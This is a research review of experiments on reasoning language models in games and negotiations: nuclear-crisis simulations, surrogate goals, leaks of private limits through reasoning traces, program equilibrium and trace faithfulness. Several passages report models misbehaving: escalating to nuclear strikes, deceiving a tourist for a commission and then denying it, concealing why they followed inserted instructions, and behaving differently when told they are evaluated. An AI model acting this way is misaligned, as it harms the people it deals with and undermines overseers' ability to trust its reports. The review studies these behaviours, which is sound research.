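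With a deadline, however, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games. It became much more aggressive when it was about to lose and had no later turn in which to recover. In one of these games, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 was bluffing again. But GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which a simulated accident turned into all-out nuclear war.

Gemini sensibly based its estimate on GPT-5.2's past behaviour, which is often the best evidence of whether a counterpart will follow through. But the deadline had changed what GPT-5.2 stood to lose by holding back. An agent that estimates the chance of harm only from a counterpart's record can be badly wrong when the counterpart's incentives change.

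None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. The mildest action any of them took, returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. The models de-escalated only by becoming less violent.

Models that never conceded may simply have been following the game's rules and story, so their behavior does not show that reasoning models generally refuse to give in. Under the rules, the side that took the more aggressive action on a turn usually gained territory, and territory determined the winner. Many of the prompts also included warnings against backing down. In one, failing to strike first would mean "certain destruction", and in another, three allies would reconsider their commitments if the leader looked weak.

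The models also used the reputation argument. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". It then chose multiple nuclear strikes. The prompt had suggested this concern, but the simulation contained no other rivals. A reputation argument is useful only if someone else is watching, so an agent that applies it everywhere can suffer heavy losses without deterring anyone.

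That game ended on the seventh turn. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, the crisis lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The scenarios differed, so the models' dispositions may not explain the whole contrast, but two agents that refuse to back down can destroy a great deal quickly.

Every model had to reason through the same steps on every turn, so there is no comparison in these games with models that act without reasoning. Differences between the models are also uncertain because there were only 21 games.

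### Making threats less harmful

Refusing threats can lead to serious damage, but giving in invites more of them. In 2017, Tobias Baumann proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal added so that counterparts will threaten it instead of something the agent's principal really cares about. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this approach in their main experiment.

For example, a business owner could make an agent care as much about a rival burning $100 of its own money as about the rival spending $100 on negative advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead of running the ads, with the same chance of getting what it wants. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the business suffers no harm.

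In the earlier example, suppose the agent gives in to half of all threats. The counterpart still follows through after 60% of refusals, at a cost of $20.

| Threat | Agent's user loses on average | Counterpart gains on average |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of real damage | $50 | $14 |
| Surrogate threat | $20 | $14 |

The user's loss falls from $50 to $20 because refusal no longer leads to damage. A surrogate goal makes exploitation less harmful to the user, but it doesn't make the agent less exploitable, because the counterpart gains just as much as before. The counterpart therefore has no reason to resist the surrogate goal.

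This works only if the agent responds to both kinds of threat the same way. If it gives in less often to surrogate threats, counterparts will prefer to threaten real damage, and if it gives in more often, they will gain more from threatening it than before. Even if it responds identically to both, a counterpart has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could be slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, but they did not test this.

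They tried four ways to give a model a surrogate goal. The simplest was to explain the idea in a prompt and tell the model to adopt the goal. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on a small set of examples that paired surrogate threats with responses that treated them like ordinary threats.

Another method had three steps. The model first decided whether a message contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the message as the equivalent ordinary threat, then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation. The fourth method was the same except that a fine-tuned model did the rewriting.

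The fresh conversation was meant to keep the model's reasoning from defeating the purpose of the surrogate threat. A model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat can work out that refusing will cause no real harm, so it may refuse more often. Here again, each refusal would be sensible as a single act but not as a policy, because counterparts would learn to go back to threatening real damage.

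| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no chain of thought | Poor | Over 10 points |
| Simple prompt, chain of thought | Poor | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Almost as good | 1–5 points |

The last column shows the change, in percentage points, in how often a model acted to stop money from burning when there was no threat. This is a rough measure of an unwanted side effect, since an agent with a badly implemented surrogate goal might waste its user's resources campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. With the simple prompt, a chain of thought roughly halved this side effect, so explicit reasoning seems to have helped the models apply the goal only when there was a threat.

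The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall, but it was unreliable with GPT-3.5. That model refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. The simple prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores on tests of general ability, but it substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some of them, apparently because Claude refused more questions.

Fine-tuning worked best when the examples came from GPT-3.5's own responses to ordinary threats. These responses included a chain of thought about the threat and never mentioned surrogate goals, so the model learned to respond to a threat to burn money with reasoning about some other harm. The researchers were surprised at how well this worked.

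These tests measured only how the target responded and included no counterpart that could choose which threat to make. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. A counterpart would also have to believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate goal, or it would keep threatening real damage. DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, among the methods AI systems might one day use to verify such commitments.

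## What can a counterpart gain from seeing the reasoning?

A commitment to refuse threats, or to pay no more than a certain price, works only if the counterpart believes it. An agent could try to make its commitment believable by showing the reasoning behind it. But that reasoning may contain information the counterpart can use against the agent, such as the most it would pay.

### Who sees a reasoning trace

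In most of the experiments described so far, each agent's reasoning stayed private. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), a study of simulated negotiations, gave some agents a private notebook for tracking both sides' concessions and assessing the opponent. A program can instead send the reasoning trace to the counterpart, as Zhao and colleagues did in their persuasion experiments. A model can also accidentally reveal part of its reasoning by continuing to reason in its reply. Even a counterpart that sees no reasoning can try to infer an agent's private information from its offers.

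Providers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show their own customers. According to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from users, Google's Gemini shows summaries, and Anthropic's Claude gives "controlled transparency" into its thinking. One reason to hide traces is that competitors could train their own models on them. Hiding traces does not guarantee that they stay private, because researchers, including Lu and colleagues, have partly recovered hidden ones. Whoever runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, sees the whole trace and can forward, edit or delete it.

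Even when a customer can see an agent's reasoning trace, the counterpart normally sees it only if the agent's operator forwards it or something goes wrong.

### What a known limit is worth

In the earlier price example, the seller would accept as little as $60, the buyer would pay up to $100, and they might settle on $80. If the seller reads the $100 limit in the buyer's trace, it can demand $100 and refuse to go lower, and the buyer has no better option than to accept.

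A visible trace can also help the buyer. If the seller reads that the buyer will walk away from any price above $75, and believes it, the seller does better to accept $75 than to lose the sale.

| What the seller believes | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite about the buyer's limit | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| The buyer will pay $100 | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| The buyer will pay no more than $75 | $75 | $25 | $15 |

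The buyer could pay $100 in all three cases, so the $75 limit is either a bluff or a rule the buyer has adopted. If the seller thinks the limit is real with probability *q* and that a bluffing buyer would pay $100, accepting $75 earns the seller $15, while holding out for $100 earns $40(1 − *q*) on average. The seller should therefore accept only if *q* is at least 62.5%. If the rule is real, the buyer will also lose every deal with a seller whose costs are above $75.

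In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured how much an agent loses by revealing its user's limit in simulated disputes and sales, such as refund claims and medical bills. The counterpart was a program that offered exactly the limit once the agent disclosed it, then kept that offer fixed. On a scale where 0 is the user's limit and 1 is the best result an honest, discreet agent could reach, a simple rule-based agent averaged 0.70. The same agent averaged 0 when it added one sentence stating the limit.

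Liu also tested 17 open-weight language models with reasoning off or at low effort. They stated the user's limit in 2–80% of negotiations, depending on the model, so a counterpart facing the worst of them can usually learn the limit without seeing a trace.

However, today's language models are much worse at exploiting a known limit than Liu's program was. For Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations over cheap goods, the table compares a seller that knew only the range of the buyer's possible limits with one that knew the exact limit. In both cases, the buyer knew only the range of the seller's possible limits. The table also shows the same comparison with the roles reversed.

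| Model | Seller's share of surplus: range known → exact limit known | Buyer's share of surplus: range known → exact limit known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.3% → 28.7% | 52.7% → 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.8% → 28.1% | 51.7% → 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.0% → 32.7% | 49.0% → 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0% → 40.8% | 44.0% → 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.6% → 41.7% | 40.4% → 34.5% |

Knowing the other side's exact limit lowered an agent's share in all ten comparisons, with or without a reasoning mode, although standard bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus. The uninformed agents opened more aggressively and conceded less, so not knowing the limit had much the same effect as a commitment to bargain hard. Informed agents may not remain at a disadvantage, since a developer could train them to use the information or give them Liu's rule.

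Revealing information can also increase the surplus. In the earlier example, delivery tomorrow was worth $15 to the buyer and cost the seller $5, so a seller who reads the buyer's valuation in the trace can propose a deal that is better for both. But the same trace probably also contains the buyer's price limit.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. After two parties reached an agreement, a language model interviewed each of them confidentially and proposed a new deal, which took effect only if both accepted. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms, which the parties had almost never included themselves. Each side gave its information to a trusted intermediary, so the information could improve the deal without giving the other side an advantage.

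### Private information in traces

An agent told to keep a secret may still write it in its reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave open models profiles of 20 invented users, with 26 facts about each, and tasks such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment. The models had to decide whether to share a particular fact, such as the user's age, and were told to replace private facts with placeholders in their reasoning.

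Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did in 5.4%. Real private data appeared in 19–78% of traces. In most of the leaks the researchers examined, the model had recalled the fact it was deciding about. An agent bargaining over a price would probably recall its price limit in the same way, because it has to compare each offer with that limit.

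Some of this reasoning also reached the counterpart, because on average 5.55% of final answers contained it. The worst model's rate was 26.4%. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give the user's age, but then began reasoning again in its reply and mentioned that the user was 41. In about 11% of the leaked answers that the researchers examined, the model instead revealed a fact because it treated a request for it as permission to share it, which a counterpart could easily exploit.

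When Green and colleagues increased the reasoning budget of three models from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without a leak rose by 9.85 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data rose by 12.35 points. Two of the models also became less willing to share facts that the task required. A larger budget may therefore protect an agent if its trace stays private, but expose its data if a counterpart can read the trace.

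Removing private data from a trace also has a drawback. When Green and colleagues replaced the data with placeholders before the model wrote its answer, the privacy score rose by about 3 points on average, but the rate of appropriate sharing fell by about 8 points. The models had evidently been using the private data to decide what to share.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares traces with final answers. Its benchmark, since revised to include newer models, uses 1,000 invented tasks to test whether an agent reveals a sensitive conclusion that it can reach only by combining several harmless facts. In one example, an agent preparing an expense report for the user's manager finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch appointment, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete agreements. It then mentions in the report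 that the user may be looking for a new job.

Four models did the tasks with reasoning off and on. The table shows how often each revealed the sensitive conclusion.

| Model | Answer, reasoning off | Answer, reasoning on | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 79.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.4% | 80.8% | 67.7% |
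| Average | 89.4% | 81.4% | 82.4% |

Reasoning somewhat reduced leaks of private information in answers and helped the models follow privacy instructions. Telling them to include only what the task required reduced leaks in answers to 69.8% with reasoning on, but only to 87.1% with it off. Gemini's low figure for traces may be partly because Google shows summaries, which can leave things out.

Although the averages for answers and traces are similar, a counterpart that could read the traces would often learn conclusions that the agents had kept out of their answers. In 440 of the 4,000 runs with reasoning on, the conclusion appeared only in the trace, and in 303 it appeared in neither place. The trace therefore revealed the conclusion in 59% of the runs where the answer did not.

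Neither study involved bargaining, and both used invented data in tasks designed to elicit leaks. Their leak rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary negotiating agent would reveal its limit.

### What offers reveal on their own

A counterpart may be able to work out an agent's limit without seeing any reasoning. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of a buyer with a secret budget of $3,000 for health insurance, whose agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase, $100, is 40% of the first, $250. If later increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017, so the seller can guess the budget to within about $20.

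Rani tested this kind of inference on 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. A formula, not a language model, generated the offers, raising them smoothly until they reached the budget in the last round. Rani then used three standard machine-learning methods to predict the budget from the offers. A prediction counted as correct if it missed the true budget by no more than 5% of the range of possible budgets, or about $300.

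The predictions were correct 82–83% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the middle of the range. Rani then added random noise to the offers, with more in the early rounds. Accuracy fell to 33–40%, and a method that adapted to the noise did only slightly better than the one it was based on.

| | Regular offers | Randomised offers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the budget | 82–83% | 33–40% |
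| Negotiations that succeeded | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Relative time to agreement | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| Final price as a share of the budget | 89.0% | 90.8% |

Randomising offers thus made negotiations fail more often and take about 43% longer. Rani treats the last row as a small improvement, but a buyer would rather pay a smaller share of its budget. The difference is about $54 for a buyer with $3,000 to spend. The simulation doesn't show how much the buyer gained from keeping its budget secret, because the predictors observed the negotiations but did not use what they learned to bargain.

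Real agents may be harder to read than a fixed formula, and their offers can mislead. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained to bargain offered $10, then $25, then $30 for a product. A counterpart that extrapolated from the increases of $15 and $5 would have estimated a limit of about $32.50 and asked for too little, because the buyer had $56 to spend.

### Cooperating by reading each other's code

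Visible reasoning could help both players in a social dilemma. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, neither player can make its choice depend on what the other does. But if each player submits a computer program that reads the other's source code before choosing, cooperation can become an equilibrium even among selfish players. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea, called program equilibrium, in 2004.

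The simplest construction is a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two CliqueBots get 5 points each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 3, because CliqueBot defects against it, so neither player has a reason to change. The players must submit their programs before play, and each program must be given the code that the other player will actually run. CliqueBot is also fragile, since a single extra space in one copy makes both defect.

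Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that avoid this problem by proving things about each other. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

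A DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search for long enough proofs. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be "both DupocBots cooperate". If *S* has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes *S* true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so it can prove *S*, and both programs cooperate.

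CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect, does much worse. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when CupodBot meets a DupocBot with the same limit on proof length, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects, so CupodBot gets 2 points and DupocBot gets 7. Two CupodBots both defect, by the same circular reasoning that leads two DupocBots to cooperate.

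Programs can also simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. To avoid an endless chain of simulations, each program sometimes cooperates without simulating, and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. If it cooperates without simulating 5% of the time, an opponent that always defects averages 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.2 points, well below the 5 points from mutual cooperation.

Program equilibrium does not guarantee cooperation, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. More generally, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) reports that program games can sustain any possible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than it could secure on its own. According to the same paper, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. So two language models might be unable to use DupocBot's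 method even if they exchanged all their weights.

### Why a trace is weaker evidence than code

A program's source code determines what it does against every opponent, while a reasoning trace only records the text from one run. The action that follows may not match the trace. In Li, Krishnan and Padman's experiments, Qwen3-32B sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one. Even a trace that faithfully reflected what determined the agent's choice would not show what the agent would have done against a different counterpart.

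The agent's operator may also be able to change the trace. Suppose two agents exchange traces before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and each trace ends with a decision to cooperate if the other's does too. One operator could send this trace and have its agent defect anyway. The counterpart would see the same trace and still cooperate, so the defecting agent would get 7 points instead of 5. Both operators have this incentive, so neither should trust the other's trace.

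Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each player can always change their action without changing what the other observes, the only possible pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

Partial information about an opponent can be enough for cooperation if nobody can fake it. Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight programs that received imperfect signals about which program they were facing. Each cooperated only if it assigned a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80%, full cooperation was impossible if signals based on the opponents' behaviour removed 47% of the uncertainty, but it became an equilibrium at 48%. When the required probability was 50%, removing 14% was enough. The thresholds depend on the programs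 included and on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Unlike a reasoning trace that its sender can edit, these signals always depended on the opponent's real program.

A trace could work as a commitment if something tied it to the action. For example, a third party that both sides trust could run the agent and release its trace and action together. DiGiovanni's model of bargaining includes trusted servers through which AI systems learn of each other's commitments. DiGiovanni also suggests that developers could write impartial bargaining norms into a model specification, a document describing how a model should behave, and let others audit it. Such a specification would be closer to source code than a trace is, because it would cover the agent's policy rather than one decision. In a repeated game, a counterpart can also compare earlier traces with the actions that followed, and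 stop trusting an agent if they didn't match.

### Language models that read each other's code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can understand an opponent's program. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent for ten rounds. A chain-of-thought prompt improved the accuracy of all ten non-reasoning models on the original code, by 4.6 to 39.5 percentage points. Mistral Small improved the most, from 40.2% to 79.7%. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 87.6% without the prompt, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones.

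Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code during the game, and the agents could revise their programs between games after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some agents were told to maximise their score honestly, others to use deception where it helped, and others simply to maximise their score.

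The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the simple maximisers took moderate advantage of the honest agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon settled on simple programs similar to tit-for-tat. After the first game, these programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on how the opponent had played. Because each game lasted ten rounds, the agents could cooperate through ordinary reciprocity, so the experiment doesn't show that visible code makes language models cooperate in a one-shot dilemma.

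Models may also respond to much weaker information than code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity between players can lead language models to cooperate. One possible justification is that similar players will probably make the same choice, so each should choose what would be best if both chose it. A counterpart could exploit a model that reasons this way by faking the signal.

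No published experiment appears to have tested what happens when a counterpart in a negotiation can read an agent's reasoning. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents wrote a description of their strategy before each program, but their opponents saw only the code. Zhao and colleagues sent the persuader's thinking to the target, which made persuasion more effective, but the two sides were not bargaining. A negotiation experiment would need to vary both whether the counterpart sees the reasoning and whether the agent knows this, because an agent that expects the other side to read its reasoning may leave out its real limit or state a false one.

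## How much of the difference is caused by the reasoning itself?

Comparing an older chat model with a newer reasoning model mixes the effect of reasoning with differences in training data, size and safety training. In the comparison between generations that de Melo and colleagues made, the tasks also differed slightly. They asked the newer models to explain every decision, but the main results for the older models come from runs without explanations. They had kept the older models' explained runs separate because asking for an explanation can change a model's behaviour.

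Training can change cooperation even when every model has to reason. In each of seven open model families, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model trained only to predict text, a second version also trained on example answers, and a third trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds, and each copy wrote a rationale before choosing. In the donation game, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit each of two others.

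| Training stage | Cooperation in the donation game (40 rounds visible) | Change in cooperation across six games when visible history grows from 2 to 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53–54% | about −1 point |
| Trained on example answers | 13–16% | about −8 points |
| Trained on preferences or rewards | 9–12% | about −11 points |

Most of the drop in cooperation had already appeared after training on example answers. The base models may have been choosing almost at random in the donation game, since they cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs. Even so, every version wrote a rationale, so a drop this large shows that researchers who compare differently trained models can wrongly attribute a large difference to reasoning.

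### Separating training from reasoning

Li and Shirado's public goods game shows what most comparisons lack. The table gives the share of trials in which each model contributed.

| Model | Answers at once | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 33% (15 steps) |
| o1 | Unknown | 20% |

Writing out its reasoning lowered GPT-4o's cooperation by 63 percentage points, but the other differences between GPT-4o and o1 could explain more than the remaining 13 points of the 76-point gap between them. If o1 would also contribute 20% of the time without reasoning, its training alone could account for the whole gap. Either cause might be enough on its own, so the two effects need not sum to 76 points.

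Switching reasoning on and off in the same model fills in a whole row of this table. Foster, Tewolde and colleagues, Affonso, and Li, Krishnan and Padman each did this with at least one model. Li and Shirado did it with Claude and Qwen, and *The Memory Curse* did it with seven open models. But a model may behave the same way in both modes because it learned in training to act that way without reasoning first.

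Li and Shirado varied the number of steps GPT-4o wrote, and Zhang and colleagues varied reasoning budgets in negotiation. But a longer trace also gives the model more computation, so these experiments can't show whether the content of the reasoning matters. To test that, researchers have to edit the trace, for example by deleting a sentence or replacing it with padding, and let the model choose again. Zhao and colleagues did this with the persuader's reasoning but not the target's.

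Isolating the effect of reasoning training would require training two copies of the same model on the same questions, one with a chain of thought and one without, and then testing both without reasoning. None of the game experiments described here does this. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model but differ in several later stages of training. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained started from the same weights as its untrained version, but its training rewarded good bargains, so comparing the two shows the effect of practice at bargaining.

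### Does the trace determine the action?

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) studies how a model's choice develops as it reasons. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each against five fixed opponents. Das and Dube cut off each reasoning trace after every sentence in turn, and at each cut they measured how likely the model was to defect and how it classified its opponent.

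The model typically settled on an action only 98% of the way through the trace. It settled on a belief about its opponent earlier, after 29% of the trace when the opponent always defected and 88% when the opponent played tit-for-tat. Changes in belief also tended to come before changes in the planned action. In one round, the model leaned toward cooperation until it concluded that its opponent always cooperated, then switched to defection about five sentences later. Stopping the trace early could therefore have changed the action, which is good evidence that the reasoning mattered for this model.

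The reasoning could also lead the model away from a correct belief. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying tit-for-tat, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in the same trace. As mutual defections filled the ten rounds it could see, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for an opponent that always defects, and kept defecting. The mistake is understandable because the two strategies look identical after enough mutual defection.

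Das and Dube also deleted individual sentences and found that some deletions strongly affected what the model was likely to write later. This test measures the effect on later text, not on the final action. Experiments that replace the reasoning in a game and record the new action are hard to find.

More direct evidence comes from outside games. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted an instruction into the reasoning trace to leave out an item the model almost always named, such as Einstein, with either an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (propagandists had misused his name). They then asked the model why it had left the item out.

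| Model | Named the item: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers. But it was an explicit order, so the experiment shows that a model usually follows a decision written in its trace. It doesn't show how much the model's ordinary reasoning affects its answers. The models also usually gave some other explanation for the omission. The admission rates may be somewhat too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list.

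### Can a model's explanation be trusted?

Faithfulness is how well a reasoning trace reflects what determined the model's action. Researchers often test it by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the trace mentions the hint when the model follows it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning ones. In another study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a model's faithfulness can depend heavily on the kind of hint.

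Such tests can also misjudge whether a trace is faithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention the hint without having used it.

Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, looked for similar gaps in a simulated economy. Models earned credits to pay for their own upkeep and made choices that affected how much another model received. The researchers changed one fact at a time, such as whether future partners would see these choices, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned that fact.

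When GLM 5.3's behaviour changed, its full reasoning trace usually included the relevant reason. But the model also treated a counterpart differently when that counterpart spent spare credits on video games, without a clear explanation in the trace. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning. Some changes in behaviour barely appeared in these summaries, but the full trace may have been more informative.

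*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) tried to check the reasoning by questioning models after a game. A restaurant adviser could earn a 20% commission by sending a tourist to a restaurant that did not suit the tourist's tastes. In one version, the prompt told the adviser to put the commission first and lie if necessary. The adviser wrote private reasoning before and during the conversation. The table shows how often each model answered yes to two questions after the game, in the 20 runs where the tourist trusted the adviser and both could see their past consultations.

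| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Were you trying to mislead the other player? | 100% | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Have you thought of techniques to deceive the tourist? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude always said it had thought of ways to deceive the tourist, but never said it had tried to mislead them. These answers are hard to reconcile with Claude's instructions and its near-perfect success at steering the tourist to the wrong restaurant, although a model can consider deception without attempting it. Pham meant the questions to show whether the models had been honest about their planning or made up explanations later, but the answers depend too much on the wording of the question to settle this.

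It is safest to treat an agent's explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the prompt or the reasoning trace. For example, if a negotiating agent gives its budget as the reason for refusing an offer, researchers can raise the budget and see whether it accepts the same offer.

### When reasoning models never reach agreement

In *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (an earlier version of *Diversity Without Fidelity*), Andric (2026) asked whether models negotiate like the people they might stand in for in a simulation. The concern was that a reasoning model might look for the best strategy, whereas people sometimes concede late or settle for a mediocre deal.

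Five agents played institutions negotiating over emergency measures in three settings. The first two settings involved a dispute over limits on financial trading, with opponents of the limits divided in the first and united in the second. The third concerned cuts to electricity supply. If the agents could not agree within 15 turns, a designated authority decided.

Andric compared each model's built-in reasoning with no reasoning and with brief reflection. In brief reflection, an agent filled in a private notebook with both sides' concessions, the state of the talks, its assessment of the opponent and the open issues. The table shows how many of the 15 runs in each setting ended in agreement.

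| Model | No reasoning | Built-in reasoning | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 0 | 13–15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 | 13–15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 5–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0–1 | – | 9–13 |

Every run with built-in reasoning ended with the authority's decision, but so did 179 of the 180 runs without reasoning. The paper's original title suggests that reasoning caused this collapse, but the later version concludes that the collapse came before any reasoning.

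Reasoning changed how the negotiations went. DeepSeek made concessions in 93% of the electricity negotiations but never reached a deal, while GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn. Looking only at the variety of DeepSeek's moves could give the false impression that reasoning had improved the negotiation.

Simple scripted agents that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, so agreement was possible. Extra thinking alone doesn't explain the notebook's advantage. In tests with Gemini, agents never agreed when they could think freely in private at the same length, or when they received a ready-made summary of everyone's concessions. The agents seem to have needed to write down the state of the negotiation for themselves. DeepSeek reached agreement in 12 of 15 runs when it used both the notebook and its built-in reasoning in the first setting, so reasoning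 did not cancel the notebook's effect.

Andric did not measure how good the results were for each agent, so the study can't show whether refusing to agree protected anyone from exploitation. The notebook may not make models more realistic either, because almost all the agreements were compromises, which Andric also considers unlike human negotiations.

### Instructions, familiar games and fixed opponents

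In many experiments, researchers tell models to maximise their own payoff, which could explain why they defect. This instruction can't explain the whole effect of reasoning, since Li and Shirado's prompt set no goal and cooperation still fell with reasoning. But reasoning models may respond more strongly to how a prompt describes the game. *SODE* (2026) scored how differently models treated generous and extortionate opponents. Changing the framing raised a reasoning model's score from 0.53 to 0.80, while an instruction-tuned model's score barely changed, from −0.03 to −0.10.

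A model may also recognise a famous game and recall the standard advice instead of reading the payoffs. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by flipping the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperation was no longer the better strategy. GPT-4o had never defected with the normal payoffs. After the change, it defected 70% of the time without a reasoning step but only 35% with one. Although the prompt did not name the game, GPT-4o identified it in its reasoning as a repeated prisoner's dilemma and recommended tit-for-tat. A second model, Mistral Nemo, hardly adapted with or without reasoning.

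This may help explain why the effects of reasoning vary so much between games. The standard advice is to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but often to begin by cooperating in a repeated one. A model that recalls this advice would cooperate less in the one-shot game and might cooperate more in the repeated one, without getting better at strategy in either.

The choice of opponents can also make reasoning look better or worse than it is. Das and Dube's model correctly identified a random opponent only 26% of the time, yet it chose the best action with an average probability of 87%, because it tended to defect when unsure and defection is the best response to random play. The same habit works badly against an opponent that cooperates until its partner defects once and then defects forever, so testing a model against only one of these opponents would make the habit look like either a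 skill or a serious weakness.

### Do models behave differently because they recognise a test?

A model that detects it is in an experiment might play the way the experimenters appear to want. Perrault and Wilder checked how often models mentioned that their situation was, or might be, a test or simulation. In one condition, the prompt described the situation as a repeated evaluation, scored on the average number of credits a model earned.

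| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told it was an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 19% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 29% |

GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a test in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. Models often failed to mention the test even when the prompt announced it, so these rates are minimum estimates of how often they recognised one. Turning reasoning off would remove most of this evidence, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning helps a model recognise a test or only makes that recognition visible.

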